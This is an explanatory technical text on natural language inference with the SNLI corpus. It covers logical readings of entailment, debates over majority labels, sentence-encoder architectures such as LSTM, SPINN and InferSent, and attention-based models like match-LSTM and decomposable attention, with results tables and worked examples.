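The strict conditional solves this by considering many situations at once. It is like the definition in terms of photos, but with situations instead. Blanck and colleagues suggest counting only situations similar enough to the real world, which allows inferences to use commonsense knowledge. The snow angel inference is then valid if, in all of these situations, girls make snow angels outdoors and in play. The remaining oddity is that if $P$ is impossible, meaning that no situation makes it true, then it both entails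 and contradicts every sentence.

The third reading avoids this by requiring the premise to be possible. Its name comes from Aristotle's logic, in which "all A are B" implies that some A exist. The requirement suits SNLI because the premises are captions of real photos, and an accurate caption of a real photo must describe something possible. Under this reading, every pair has exactly one label, and an impossible premise is neutral towards every hypothesis.

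Three captions illustrate the difference this makes. $P$ is the caption about the white dog jumping for a toy, $H$ is "An animal is jumping to catch an object", and $Z$ is an invented caption, "The animal is lying fast asleep".

1. $P$ entails $H$, so every photo that fits $P$ also fits $H$.
2. $H$ contradicts $Z$, so no photo that fits $H$ fits $Z$.
3. A photo that fits $P$ therefore cannot fit $Z$, which means that $P$ contradicts $Z$.

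This pattern holds under all three readings. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses it as a rule that classifiers ought to obey. The rule assumes that "the animal" refers to the same animal throughout. If $Z$ were about another animal asleep in the background, step 2 would fail.

In the opposite direction, from $Z$ to $P$, the readings differ. Under the strict conditional, $Z$ must contradict $P$, since they are never true together. Under existential import, $Z$ contradicts $P$ only if $Z$ is also possible. A sleeping animal is possible, so both readings give contradiction here. But if $Z$ were "The animal is fast asleep and wide awake", $Z$ would both contradict and entail $P$ under the strict conditional, while the pair would be neutral under existential import. So under existential import, the labels in steps 1 and 2 guarantee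 only that $Z$ does not entail $P$.

If $P$ entails $H$ and contradicts $Z$, $H$ does not necessarily contradict $Z$. In SNLI, for example, "A brown dog is running across the snowy ground" entails "A dog is outside" and contradicts "A dog is asleep", but dogs can sleep outside.

### Which reading fits the data

SNLI doesn't contain the pairs needed to test these patterns directly, since its hypotheses never serve as premises. Blanck and colleagues instead tested a classifier trained on the corpus, reasoning that its predictions would show which relations the labels encode.

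They first had language models write new hypotheses, using SNLI hypotheses as the premises and instructions much like the original ones. This gave them chains of three sentences with two known labels. They then formed new pairs by reversing a pair, joining two hypotheses written for the same caption, or joining the two ends of a chain. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa trained on SNLI, with 75,000 of the SNLI pairs replaced by ones written by a DeepSeek model. The main results cover only cases where the classifier labelled the original pairs correctly. Each entry below gives what a reading implies for the new pair and how often the classifier's label was consistent with it.

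| Known labels | New pair | Strict conditional | Existential import |
|---|---|---|---|
| P contradicts H | H, then P | contradiction (79.5%) | not entailment (99.6%) |
| P entails H | H, then P | nothing | not contradiction (97.6%) |
| P is neutral towards H | H, then P | not contradiction (91.3%) | nothing |
| P entails H, H contradicts Z | P, then Z | contradiction (98.3%) | contradiction (98.3%) |
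| P entails H, H contradicts Z | Z, then P | contradiction (74.3%) | not entailment (99.9%) |
| P contradicts H, H is neutral towards Z | Z, then P | not entailment (99.5%) | nothing |

Blanck and colleagues conclude that existential import fits the predictions better, but say they cannot yet fully separate the two readings. The last row, for example, has a very high score for a pattern valid only under the strict conditional.

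Even this cautious conclusion seems to favor existential import a little too much. In the first and fifth rows, where the gap is largest, the strict conditional implies one particular label, while existential import rules out only one of the three. A classifier that guessed at random would therefore agree with the strict conditional about 33% of the time and with existential import about 67%. The two readings also differ only if some sentence is impossible, and few descriptions of everyday scenes are impossible. When the sentences are possible, both readings imply that a reversed contradiction is still a contradiction, so the 20.1% that the classifier labeled neutral count against both.

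Coreference may explain many of those cases. Blanck and colleagues examined 50 reversed contradictions that the classifier had labelled neutral. In 25 of them, the reversal put "The man" in the first sentence and "A man" in the second, which a reader could easily take for two different men. Only 8 of 50 reversed pairs that the classifier still labelled contradiction did so. The size of the effect also depends on the training data. When the replacement pairs came from a Llama model instead, agreement with the strict conditional on reversed contradictions rose from 79.5% to 87.3%.

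High scores don't necessarily show that the classifier follows a rule. In the chain from $P$ through $H$ to $Z$, it predicted contradiction 98.3% of the time when $P$ entailed $H$, but also 87.1% of the time when $P$ was neutral towards $H$ and no contradiction followed. Blanck and colleagues found that, in general, a sentence that had been the hypothesis of a contradiction tended to get the same label again with a new premise.

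Two of the researchers also labelled 100 new pairs by hand, including 20 that joined the ends of a chain. For 5 of those 20, they settled on a label that both modal readings rule out. In one, a man is getting his feet wet in front of a wall with a picture of a face, and the chain implied that he is outdoors, but both researchers chose neutral. Some of these failures may come from wrong labels within the chain, since the researchers also disagreed with 4 of the 20 machine-written pairs they checked. But we would also expect such failures if the links are defeasible, because two inferences that are each reasonable can add up to one that isn't, and none of the three readings allows for that.

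### Whether a majority can define inference

If no logical definition quite matches the labels, perhaps human judgment defines them, so that a hypothesis follows from a premise if most people say it does. Researchers disagree about whether this definition is legitimate.

Christopher Manning, one of SNLI's creators, defended a similar view long before the corpus existed. In *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning (2006) described the task as drawing conclusions from a text as a human would, with whatever common sense that requires. In another paper from that year, quoted in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, he proposed the standard of "what a human would be happy to infer from a piece of text". He said the judges should be awake, careful and reasonably well informed, but not semanticists. This standard suits programs that answer questions or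 search documents, since their users will draw ordinary conclusions too.

Bowman adds a scientific reason. SNLI's annotators were not experts and had no manual, so their labels record what they intuitively took each sentence to mean, and linguists can use such data to study meaning. If experts had instead annotated the sentences with logical formulas, they would have needed a theory of meaning to do so, and the data could hardly test that theory independently.

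*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* objects that majority labels provide no basis for calling an inference correct, because decades of psychological research have shown that people reason badly in systematic ways. If most annotators commit a fallacy, a classifier that commits it too will get a higher score. This is likely a bigger danger for arguments about probability than for the image captions in SNLI.

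Zaenen and colleagues had already found what they considered clear errors in the first RTE data. The annotators had accepted that "Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain" entails that green cards are now difficult to get, but something can become harder and still be easy. The annotators were also inconsistent about background knowledge. One pair required readers to know that BSE stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy, while another apparently did not allow them to know that "Teen Spirit" is short for the title of a Nirvana song. This second complaint matters even if a corpus is meant only to describe how people understand sentences, because it can't do that if the annotators are unsure what they may assume.

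SNLI has similar cases. *Grounded Textual Entailment* (2018) examined a sample of SNLI test pairs and discarded those whose gold label it considered wrong. One premise was "A white greyhound dog wearing a muzzle runs around a track", with the hypothesis "The dog is racing other dogs" and the gold label entailment. The dog could be training alone. But the girl making a snow angel could also be in a ski hall, and hardly anyone would call that label a mistake. The difference seems to be one of degree, since greyhounds run alone on tracks more often than people make snow angels indoors.

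The two sides are partly discussing different questions. Whether "males" suggests men, or "two dogs" rules out a third, depends on how people use English, and the majority view of ordinary readers is about the best evidence of that. But a majority can be wrong about whether a muzzled greyhound on a track must be racing other dogs, because that depends on facts about greyhounds. SNLI's labels include both kinds of judgment, and the corpus doesn't mark which kind a given label rests on.

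## Classifiers that turn each sentence into one vector

The linear classifier that reached 78.2% partly used pairs of words, one from each sentence. Bowman and colleagues prevented their neural networks from using such pairs by requiring each network to turn the premise into one vector and the hypothesis into another, without using either sentence to interpret the other. A classifier then chose a label from the two vectors. A network that turns a sentence into a vector of fixed size is called a sentence encoder.

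They knew that this rule excluded possibly stronger models that compare words and phrases directly, but they wanted to test how well a vector can hold the meaning of a sentence, and they thought a good sentence vector might be useful for other tasks. Bowman later argued that inference requires more informative vectors than sentiment analysis, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. A vector that preserves little more than the tone could be enough for that decision. For inference, it also has to preserve who is doing what, where, and how many of them there are, because a hypothesis can be about any of these.

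The computer scientist Ray Mooney was skeptical of this approach, quipping that you cannot cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector (with expletives before "sentence" and "vector"). *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) takes its title from his quip.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

The simplest encoder adds up the word vectors. A sum is the same in any order, so "A man bit a dog" and "A dog bit a man" get identical sentence vectors.

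A recurrent neural network (RNN) instead reads the words in order and updates a vector, called its state, after each one:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the current word and $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous word. Training sets the parameters $W$, $U$ and $b$, which are the same at every step. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The state after the last word serves as the sentence vector. Since each state depends on the one before, changing the order of the words changes the result.

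The weakness of this design is that the network recomputes its whole state at every word, so the effect of early words tends to fade. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second vector, the memory $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors component by component, and $g_t$ is the new content from the current word. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates with components between 0 and 1. They control, respectively, how much of the old memory stays, how much new content enters and how much of the memory appears in the state. The network computes the gates from the current word and the previous state, so it can treat "not" differently from "the".

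Suppose reading "not" sets one component of the memory to 0.8 and nothing new enters this component for the next ten words. After those ten words, the component is still at 0.48 if its $f$ gate stays at 0.95, but below 0.001 if the gate stays at 0.5.

### The 2015 networks

Bowman and colleagues ran two copies of the same encoder, one on the premise and one on the hypothesis. A tanh layer first reduced each word vector from 300 numbers to 100, and the encoder then produced 100 numbers per sentence. The resulting 200 numbers passed through three more tanh layers, each with 200 outputs, and a softmax gave the probabilities of the three labels. Training adjusted the encoder and the classifier together. With three different encoders, the accuracies were:

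| Encoder | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| Plain RNN | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| LSTM | 84.8% | 77.6% |

The LSTM beat the sum-of-words model by only 2.3 points, or about 226 test pairs, and its accuracy varied by up to half a point between evaluations near the end of training. The plain RNN, which also takes word order into account, did worse than the sum-of-words model.

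The gap is probably small partly because SNLI pairs rarely depend on word order and partly because these networks made poor use of it. A larger LSTM, with 300 numbers per sentence and about 3 million parameters instead of 220,000, reached 80.6% a year later, so the design could do better than the first LSTM had shown. But a model that cannot distinguish a man biting a dog from a dog biting a man still got three quarters of the test right, which would be impossible if most pairs depended on order.

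Reaching the 2015 model's 75.3% accuracy requires learning something about words from SNLI. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on averaged GloVe vectors and got only 54.0%. The 2015 model most likely did better because it also adjusted the word vectors during training.

Bowman and colleagues list mistakes involving both words and word order. The models often labeled pairs neutral when the answer depended on how "beach" relates to "surf" or "sprinter" to "runner", even though these words were common in the training data. All of them predicted that "A young girl throws sand toward the ocean" entails "A girl can't stand the ocean". All of them also misclassified the pair with the premise "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" and the hypothesis "A soup bowl prepares a woman".

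### Transfer to SICK

The LSTM does not seem to have learned a general way of representing scenes, because it did poorly on SICK, which is built from similar descriptions. Without further training, it scored 46.7% on the SICK test set, ten points below the score for always answering "neutral". It labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral.

Bowman and colleagues suspect subtle differences in how the two projects presented the task to annotators. One could be SNLI's photo scenario, under which descriptions of unrelated scenes count as contradictions.

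Further training on SICK raised accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 71.3% from training on SICK alone. Only the softmax layer and the vectors for words not in SNLI had to start afresh. The researchers began with small adjustments so that the new training would not quickly erase the old. The gain of 9.5 points shows that much of what the network had learned from SNLI was useful for SICK, although its original decisions about labels were not. Human annotators agree on about 84% of SICK pairs, which left little room for further improvement.

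### Encoders that follow the grammar

A standard view in linguistics is that people build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its phrases. In "the cat sat down", "the" combines with "cat", "sat" combines with "down", then the two phrases combine. An LSTM doesn't have this phrase structure built in. *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching* (2015) used grammatical trees to extract local features from each sentence, and reached 82.1% accuracy.

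Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues (2016), in *A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding*, followed the tree all the way to the top. Their encoder, SPINN, keeps a stack of the phrases built so far and has two operations. SHIFT puts the next word on the stack, and REDUCE replaces the top two items with one vector for the combined phrase. For "the cat sat down", the steps are:

1. SHIFT "the", then SHIFT "cat".
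2. REDUCE, which gives a vector for "the cat".
3. SHIFT "sat", then SHIFT "down".
4. REDUCE, which gives a vector for "sat down".
5. REDUCE, which gives a vector for the whole sentence.

REDUCE works like a step of an LSTM with two previous memories instead of one, each with its own gate:

$$c = f_{\text{left}} \odot c_{\text{left}} + f_{\text{right}} \odot c_{\text{right}} + i \odot g$$

A small additional LSTM, the tracker, reads the sentence from left to right. It supplies context that the tree leaves out, such as earlier words that help determine the sense of an ambiguous word. The tree can come from a separate parser, or SPINN can use the tracker's state to predict the operations that build it.

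| Encoder | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| LSTM without a tree | 80.6% |
| Tree supplied, no tracker | 80.9% |
| Tree supplied, with tracker | 83.2% |
| Tree predicted by SPINN, with tracker | 82.6% |

The tree alone added just 0.3 points, and the tracker added another 2.3. When SPINN predicted its own operations, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, even though most sentences got a partly invalid sequence that left out a few words or included a few empty ones. So correct grammar probably doesn't account for much of the improvement. *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (2018) supports this conclusion. It compared several kinds of tree encoder and found that trivial trees, built without any grammar, gave better results than grammatical ones.

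Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues found two kinds of pairs on which SPINN had a clearer advantage. On pairs whose premise had 20 words or more, the best version scored 80.2% and the LSTM 76.7%. When the hypothesis contained a "not" or "n't" that the premise lacked, all the tree encoders scored above 73% and the LSTM scored 67%. But only 1.4% of test pairs have such a hypothesis, so a six-point gap is about eight pairs.

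### Max pooling and the feature vector

The next improvement came from a simpler design. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) compared seven encoders trained on SNLI. The best, released as InferSent, scored 84.5%. It is a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), in which one LSTM reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards. Joining their states at each word gives a vector that reflects the words on both sides.

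The encoder then reduces these vectors, one per word, to a single vector for the sentence. InferSent uses max pooling, which takes the largest value of each component across all the words. If a component is 0.1 at "a", 0.7 at "man" and −0.2 at "sleeps", the sentence vector gets 0.7. Averaging would give 0.2, because the other words would dilute the strong signal from "man". With averaging, the same BiLSTM scored 78.2%, which is 6.3 points lower than with max pooling.

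Before the classifier chooses a label, it needs some way to compare the premise vector $u$ and the hypothesis vector $v$. The 2015 networks simply put the two end to end. InferSent also includes the absolute difference and the product of each pair of components, much like the matching layer in *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*:

$$[\,u;\; v;\; |u-v|;\; u*v\,]$$

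With three numbers per sentence, an invented example would be:

| Part | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| $v$ | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| $\lvert u-v\rvert$ | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| $u*v$ | 0.72 | −0.12 | 0.25 |

The classifier receives all twelve numbers. The difference shows that the vectors differ mainly in the second component, and the negative product shows that they have opposite signs there. A network could compute similar quantities from $u$ and $v$, but it would have to learn how. The difference and product are the same in either sentence order, so the classifier also needs $u$ and $v$ to distinguish "dogs" entailing "animals" from the reverse. InferSent's sentence vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so its classifier receives 16,384.

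### Self-attentive encoders

Max pooling follows a fixed rule, but an encoder can also learn which words to emphasise. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) replaces pooling with self-attention, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weighted word vectors:

$$s_i = q^\top \tanh(W h_i), \qquad a = \text{softmax}(s), \qquad u = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of word $i$ in its context, and $q$ is a learned vector that scores how informative the word is. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so the word with the highest score contributes most to the sentence vector. An encoder can have several $q$ vectors, and each may pick out a different aspect of the sentence. The weights are computed from one sentence alone, so those for the premise are the same whatever the hypothesis is.

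In the basic version, $q$ is also the same for every sentence once training is over. Yoon, Lee and Lee (2018), in *Dynamic Self-Attention*, compute it from the sentence instead. Their encoder starts with equal weights, forms the weighted sum, and then raises the scores of words whose vectors match that sum before weighting them again. On top of the same lower layers, a fixed $q$ gave 84.6% and this procedure gave 86.8%. Running eight copies in parallel raised the score to 87.4%, the highest for any sentence encoder in the list kept by the Stanford NLP Group. That list gives the following figures for the main designs:

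| Encoder | Numbers per sentence | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (2015) | 100 | 220,000 | 77.6% |
| LSTM (2016) | 300 | 3.0 million | 80.6% |
| Tree-based convolution (2015) | 300 | 3.5 million | 82.1% |
| SPINN, tree supplied (2016) | 300 | 3.7 million | 83.2% |
| BiLSTM with max pooling (2017) | 4,096 | 40 million | 84.5% |
| Dynamic self-attention (2018) | 2,400 | 7.0 million | 87.4% |

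Sentence encoders therefore gained almost ten points in three years. About three of those points came from enlarging the LSTM. Size cannot explain all the rest, because the best encoder has less than a fifth of InferSent's parameters.

### What the vectors were good for elsewhere

Conneau, Kiela and colleagues were less interested in SNLI scores than in sentence vectors that would work for many tasks. To test this, they left the trained encoder unchanged and fed its vectors to simple classifiers for other tasks. Their main rival was SkipThought, an encoder that learns from books by predicting the sentences around a given one. The best version of SkipThought had trained for a month on 64 million sentences, while theirs took less than a day on SNLI. Some of the accuracies were:

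| Source of the sentence vectors | Film reviews | Product reviews | SICK inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, ignoring order | 78.7% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| BiLSTM with max pooling, untrained | 77.5% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| SkipThought, original version | 76.5% | 80.1% | 82.3% |
| SkipThought, best version | 79.4% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| BiLSTM with max pooling, trained on SNLI | 79.9% | 84.6% | 86.3% |

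The encoder trained on SNLI did best on all three, and on SICK it also passed the best hand-engineered system. But the network in the second row, which has random parameters and uses GloVe vectors as its only learned component, comes within about three points. Word vectors therefore already provide most of what these tasks need, which casts doubt on the claim that SNLI teaches an encoder what sentences mean. *No Training Required* (2019) found the same with other random encoders, which came close to InferSent and SkipThought and sometimes did better.

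The benefit was larger for measuring how similar two sentences are. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) started from BERT, a pretrained network like RoBERTa. BERT normally reads both sentences of a pair together, so finding the two most similar sentences among 10,000 requires almost 50 million comparisons and takes about 65 hours. An encoder processes each sentence only once, which takes about 5 seconds for all 10,000, and comparing the vectors by their cosines then takes about a hundredth of a second.

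Without further training, BERT's outputs made poor sentence vectors. Reimers and Gurevych ranked sentence pairs by the cosine similarity of their vectors and compared that ranking with human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Averaged BERT outputs had a mean score of 54.8 across seven datasets, below averaged GloVe vectors at 61.3 and InferSent at 65.0. The smaller version of Sentence-BERT reached 74.9 after less than 20 minutes of training on SNLI and MultiNLI.

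This works even though the inference labels contain no similarity ratings, and the feature vector seems to be the reason. When the classifier received only $u$ and $v$ during training, the vectors scored 66.0 on one similarity dataset. When it also received $|u-v|$, they scored 80.8, and adding the product did not help further. Including the difference presumably trains the encoder to put sentences with similar meanings close together.

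### Dependence on individual words

None of these results shows whether the vectors represent how the words of a sentence fit together. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with comparisons like the example of Anne and Bob, on which a model without access to order cannot score above 50%. There were three types, with 14,670 pairs each. Swapping X and Z in any of the entailed sentences below makes it a contradiction:

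| Type | Entailed by "X is more Y than Z" | InferSent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | X is more Y than Z | 50.4% |
| More and less | Z is less Y than X | 50.4% |
| Not | Z is not more Y than X | 45.2% |

InferSent, which Dasgupta and colleagues had trained on SNLI to 84.8% accuracy, did no better than a model that ignores word order. It mostly predicted entailment when the two sentences had the same words, and contradiction when only one contained "less" or "not".

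Relying on these cues helps on SNLI. Of the 1,000 pairs with the highest proportion of shared words, only 8.5% are contradictions. Contradictions make up 61.2% of pairs whose sentences contain words with opposite meanings and 58.4% of pairs with a negation. The explanation doesn't fit "more" and "less" as well, because pairs that contain opposites and share many words are less often contradictions (28.9%) than entailments (34.3%). InferSent seems to have treated opposites as a sign of contradiction more broadly than the data justified.

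Other tests also suggest that training on inference preserves words better than their order. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues trained a BiLSTM with max pooling on SNLI and MultiNLI, then tried to recover simple facts from its sentence vectors. Their accuracy was 87.3% at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, but only 65.1% at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. On the swap test, guessing gives 50% and people score 98%. Vectors from the same network before training gave 70.6%, so learning inference had made word order harder to recover.

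In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled every word in both sentences. InferSent gave the same label to 82% of the shuffled versions of SNLI test pairs it had labelled correctly. A model that ignored word order would keep its label for all of them. This InferSent was trained on MultiNLI and labelled only 56% of the original SNLI pairs correctly, so the 82% figure may be different for an InferSent trained on SNLI.

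Dasgupta and colleagues found that a single vector can represent word order. They added 40,000 comparison pairs to the SNLI training set and retrained InferSent from scratch. It then got over 99% of new comparisons right and still scored 85.0% on SNLI. The new comparisons followed the same few patterns as the ones in training, so this doesn't prove that InferSent had learned how words combine in general. But it shows that the design can represent who is more cheerful than whom, and that training on SNLI alone does little to encourage this. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* likewise attributes what these encoders learn largely to their training data.

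### The cost of separate vectors

Even with better data, an encoder has to turn the premise into a vector without using the hypothesis. One SNLI premise describes a man in glasses and a ragged costume who plays an electric guitar and sings while a drummer accompanies him. The hypothesis might be about the glasses, the costume, the guitar or the drummer, so the premise vector has to preserve all of them, along with who is doing what. The classifier then has to find the relevant detail among hundreds or thousands of numbers, with no record of which word each number came from.

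Reimers and Gurevych observed this problem when they tested how well BERT and Sentence-BERT rated the similarity of pairs of arguments about gun control, the death penalty and gay marriage. The two networks scored within a point of each other when training covered all three topics, but Sentence-BERT fell about 7 points behind when the test topic was left out of training. BERT could compare the arguments word by word, while Sentence-BERT had to map each unfamiliar argument to a suitable vector before comparing them.

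The Stanford NLP Group's list of SNLI results includes two networks that researchers tested both with and without attention between the sentences. CAFE scored 85.9% with a separate vector for each sentence and 88.5% with attention. The Densely-Connected Recurrent and Co-Attentive Network scored 86.5% with separate vectors and 88.9% with attention. The versions with attention had about a million more parameters, but that is unlikely to explain the gain, since InferSent has 40 million parameters and scored lower than all four versions.

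## Classifiers that compare the two sentences word by word

Early neural machine translation systems turned the source sentence into one vector of fixed size and generated the whole translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), which predates SNLI, they let their network search the source sentence again for each word it produced, a technique called attention. In inference, attention lets a network look up the relevant part of the premise for each word of the hypothesis.

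### How attention works

Suppose a network has a vector $h_i$ for each premise word and has reached word $j$ of the hypothesis. Attention then takes three steps:

1. Give each premise word a score $e_{ij}$ for how relevant it is to the hypothesis word.
2. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, using softmax.
3. Average the premise vectors with these weights.

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{kj})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, h_i$$

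If the premise is about two dogs running through a field and the hypothesis word is "animals", a trained network might give "dogs" a weight of 0.9 and divide the rest among the other premise words. The average $c_j$ is then close to the vector for "dogs". This pairing is a soft alignment, because every premise word gets some weight. Because the alignment is soft, a small change in the parameters changes the weights slightly, so training can improve the alignment gradually. Training requires only the label of each sentence pair, so nobody has to mark which words correspond.

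Unlike the weights in a self-attentive encoder, these depend on both sentences, so the same premise gets different weights for different hypotheses.

### The first attention models for SNLI

Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, added attention to LSTMs in stages. They began with one LSTM that reads the premise and passes its memory to a second, which reads the hypothesis. The premise still has to fit into that memory, but the network can now use it while reading the hypothesis. They then added attention over the premise, applied either once after the whole hypothesis or at each of its words.

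| Version | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory handed over, no attention | 111,000 | 80.9% |
| The same, enlarged | 252,000 | 81.4% |
| Attention once, after the last hypothesis word | 242,000 | 82.3% |
| Attention at every hypothesis word | 252,000 | 83.5% |

Attention therefore added 2.1 points between models of roughly equal size. The gain from 77.6% for the 2015 encoders to 80.9% is harder to attribute, because Rocktäschel and colleagues also used different word vectors and mostly kept them fixed during training.

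The attention weights often look sensible. In one pair, where the premise mentioned a pink coat and the hypothesis a different colour, the network gave weight to "pink" but not to "yellow", the colour of a toy. It also aligned "trashcan" with "garbage can", and "kids" with both "boy" and "girl". When the two sentences were unrelated, the weight went to function words such as articles. Rocktäschel and colleagues chose these examples by hand and warn against reading too much into them, because the final layer also receives the last state of the hypothesis LSTM and can predict a label without using the attention.

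Wang and Jiang (2015), in *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM*, pointed out that this design still combines everything it takes from the premise into one vector before predicting a label. Their match-LSTM instead compares the sentences at each hypothesis word. It joins the word's vector to the attention average $c_j$, and another LSTM processes these joined vectors in order. The final state of that LSTM determines the label.

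The match-LSTM reached 86.1%. With smaller vectors it scored 85.7%, while Wang and Jiang's own version of the earlier attention model scored 82.6% at the same vector size. Replacing the LSTM states of both sentences with plain word vectors lowered the best score only to 85.3%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the matching.

An alignment can pair words with different meanings. For the premise "A dog jumping for a Frisbee in the snow" and a hypothesis about a cat washing its face, the network aligned "cat" with "dog" and "washed" with "jumping". These were the closest counterparts available, and their difference in meaning is good evidence of contradiction. Wang and Jiang also added an artificial word, NULL, to the premise so that hypothesis words without a counterpart, such as "whiskers", could align with it.

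Wang and Jiang then examined the gates of the matching LSTM. The gate that admits new content was open wider for content words (0.347 on average) than for common function words (0.287), and wider still for "not" (0.444). The gate that preserves old memory averaged 0.446 for entailments, 0.507 for neutral pairs and 0.536 for contradictions. They suggest that the network retains mismatches and predicts entailment if it finds none. The averages fit this idea, but they differ by less than the standard deviations within each label, so the support is fairly weak.

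About 83% of the match-LSTM's errors involved the neutral label. It confused entailment with contradiction on only 236 test pairs. Deciding whether a detail in the hypothesis goes beyond the premise was evidently harder than telling entailment from contradiction.

### Decomposable attention

If a network relies mainly on matching words, it might not need LSTMs at all. Parikh and colleagues argued for this with a sentence about Bob, who is in his room but "cannot sleep" because there is "thunder and lightning" outside. Fitting the whole sentence's meaning into a vector is difficult, but aligning "Bob" with "Bob" and "awake" with "cannot sleep" is enough to see that "Bob is awake" follows. Aligning "sunny" with "thunder and lightning" is likewise enough to see that "It is sunny outside" contradicts the sentence.

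Their decomposable attention model does this with three small networks, $F$, $G$ and $H$. Let $a_i$ be the vector of premise word $i$ and $b_j$ the vector of hypothesis word $j$.

**Attend.** The score of a word pair is the dot product of two transformed vectors, which means multiplying them component by component and adding up the results:

$$e_{ij} = F(a_i)\cdot F(b_j)$$

Softmax turns the scores into weights in both directions. Each premise word gets an average $\beta_i$ of the hypothesis vectors, and each hypothesis word gets an average $\alpha_j$ of the premise vectors:

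$$\beta_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}\, b_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \sum_i \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{kj})}\, a_i$$

**Compare.** $G$ receives each word together with its average and produces a comparison vector:

$$v_{1,i} = G([a_i;\, \beta_i]), \qquad v_{2,j} = G([b_j;\, \alpha_j])$$

**Aggregate.** The model adds up the comparison vectors of each sentence, and $H$ turns the two sums into scores for the three labels:

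$$v_1 = \sum_i v_{1,i}, \qquad v_2 = \sum_j v_{2,j}, \qquad \hat{y} = H([v_1;\, v_2])$$

Here is an invented example with the premise "dogs run outside" and the hypothesis "animals sleep outside". Suppose $F$ gives these vectors:

| Word | Output of $F$ |
|---|---|
| dogs | (2, 0, 0) |
| run | (0, 2, 0) |
| outside | (0, 0, 2) |
| animals | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| sleep | (0.5, 1, 0) |

The score of "dogs" with "sleep" is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The next table gives all nine scores, followed in brackets by the weight of each premise word for the hypothesis word at the top of the column:

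| | animals | sleep | outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | 3 (0.909) | 1 (0.245) | 0 (0.018) |
| **run** | 0 (0.045) | 2 (0.665) | 0 (0.018) |
| **outside** | 0 (0.045) | 0 (0.090) | 4 (0.965) |

"Sleep" aligns mainly with "run". If the word vectors of "dogs", "run" and "outside" are (0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.4, 0.3), the average for "sleep" is

$$0.245\,(0.8,\,0.1) + 0.665\,(0.1,\,0.9) + 0.090\,(-0.4,\,0.3) = (0.23,\,0.65)$$

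$G$ now compares the vector of "sleep" with (0.23, 0.65). In the real model, $G$ outputs 200 numbers without fixed meanings, but suppose it outputs three, one for each label in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction. Comparing "animals" with "dogs" gives (1, 0, 0), "outside" with "outside" gives (1, 0, 0), and "sleep" with "run" gives (0, 0, 3). The hypothesis words add up to (2, 0, 3). If the premise words give the same total and $H$ simply adds the two, the label scores are 4, 0 and 6. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.119, 0.002 and 0.879, so the model predicts "contradiction" because the one strong mismatch scores higher than the two matches combined.

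### What a model without word order can do

These equations don't use word positions, so shuffling a sentence changes the order in which the model adds up its comparison vectors, but not the sum. The model still scored 86.3% with about 380,000 parameters, slightly above the match-LSTM, which has five times as many parameters. It also suits parallel hardware because it can process all the words at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order.

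A version that partly accounts for word order scored 86.8%. It applies attention within each sentence before aligning the two, with an adjustment for the distance between words. All distances above ten words get the same adjustment.

The best comparison for Parikh and colleagues' model is the 2015 network that adds up the word vectors of each sentence separately, which also ignores word order and scored 75.3%. Their model scored 11 points higher, and most of that gain probably comes from comparing words across the sentences. Replacing the sum with an LSTM had gained 2.3 points in 2015. Parikh and colleagues conclude that, at least for this task, pairwise comparisons matter more than a representation of the whole sentence.

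Researchers often took an encoder's score above the sum-of-words model as evidence that it used the relations between words. Dasgupta and colleagues object that such a baseline usually receives only an average of the word vectors, which loses some information about the words. A network can therefore beat it just by preserving more information about which words occur. Decomposable attention does this, and its score of 86.3% is higher than that of InferSent, which processes every sentence in both directions.

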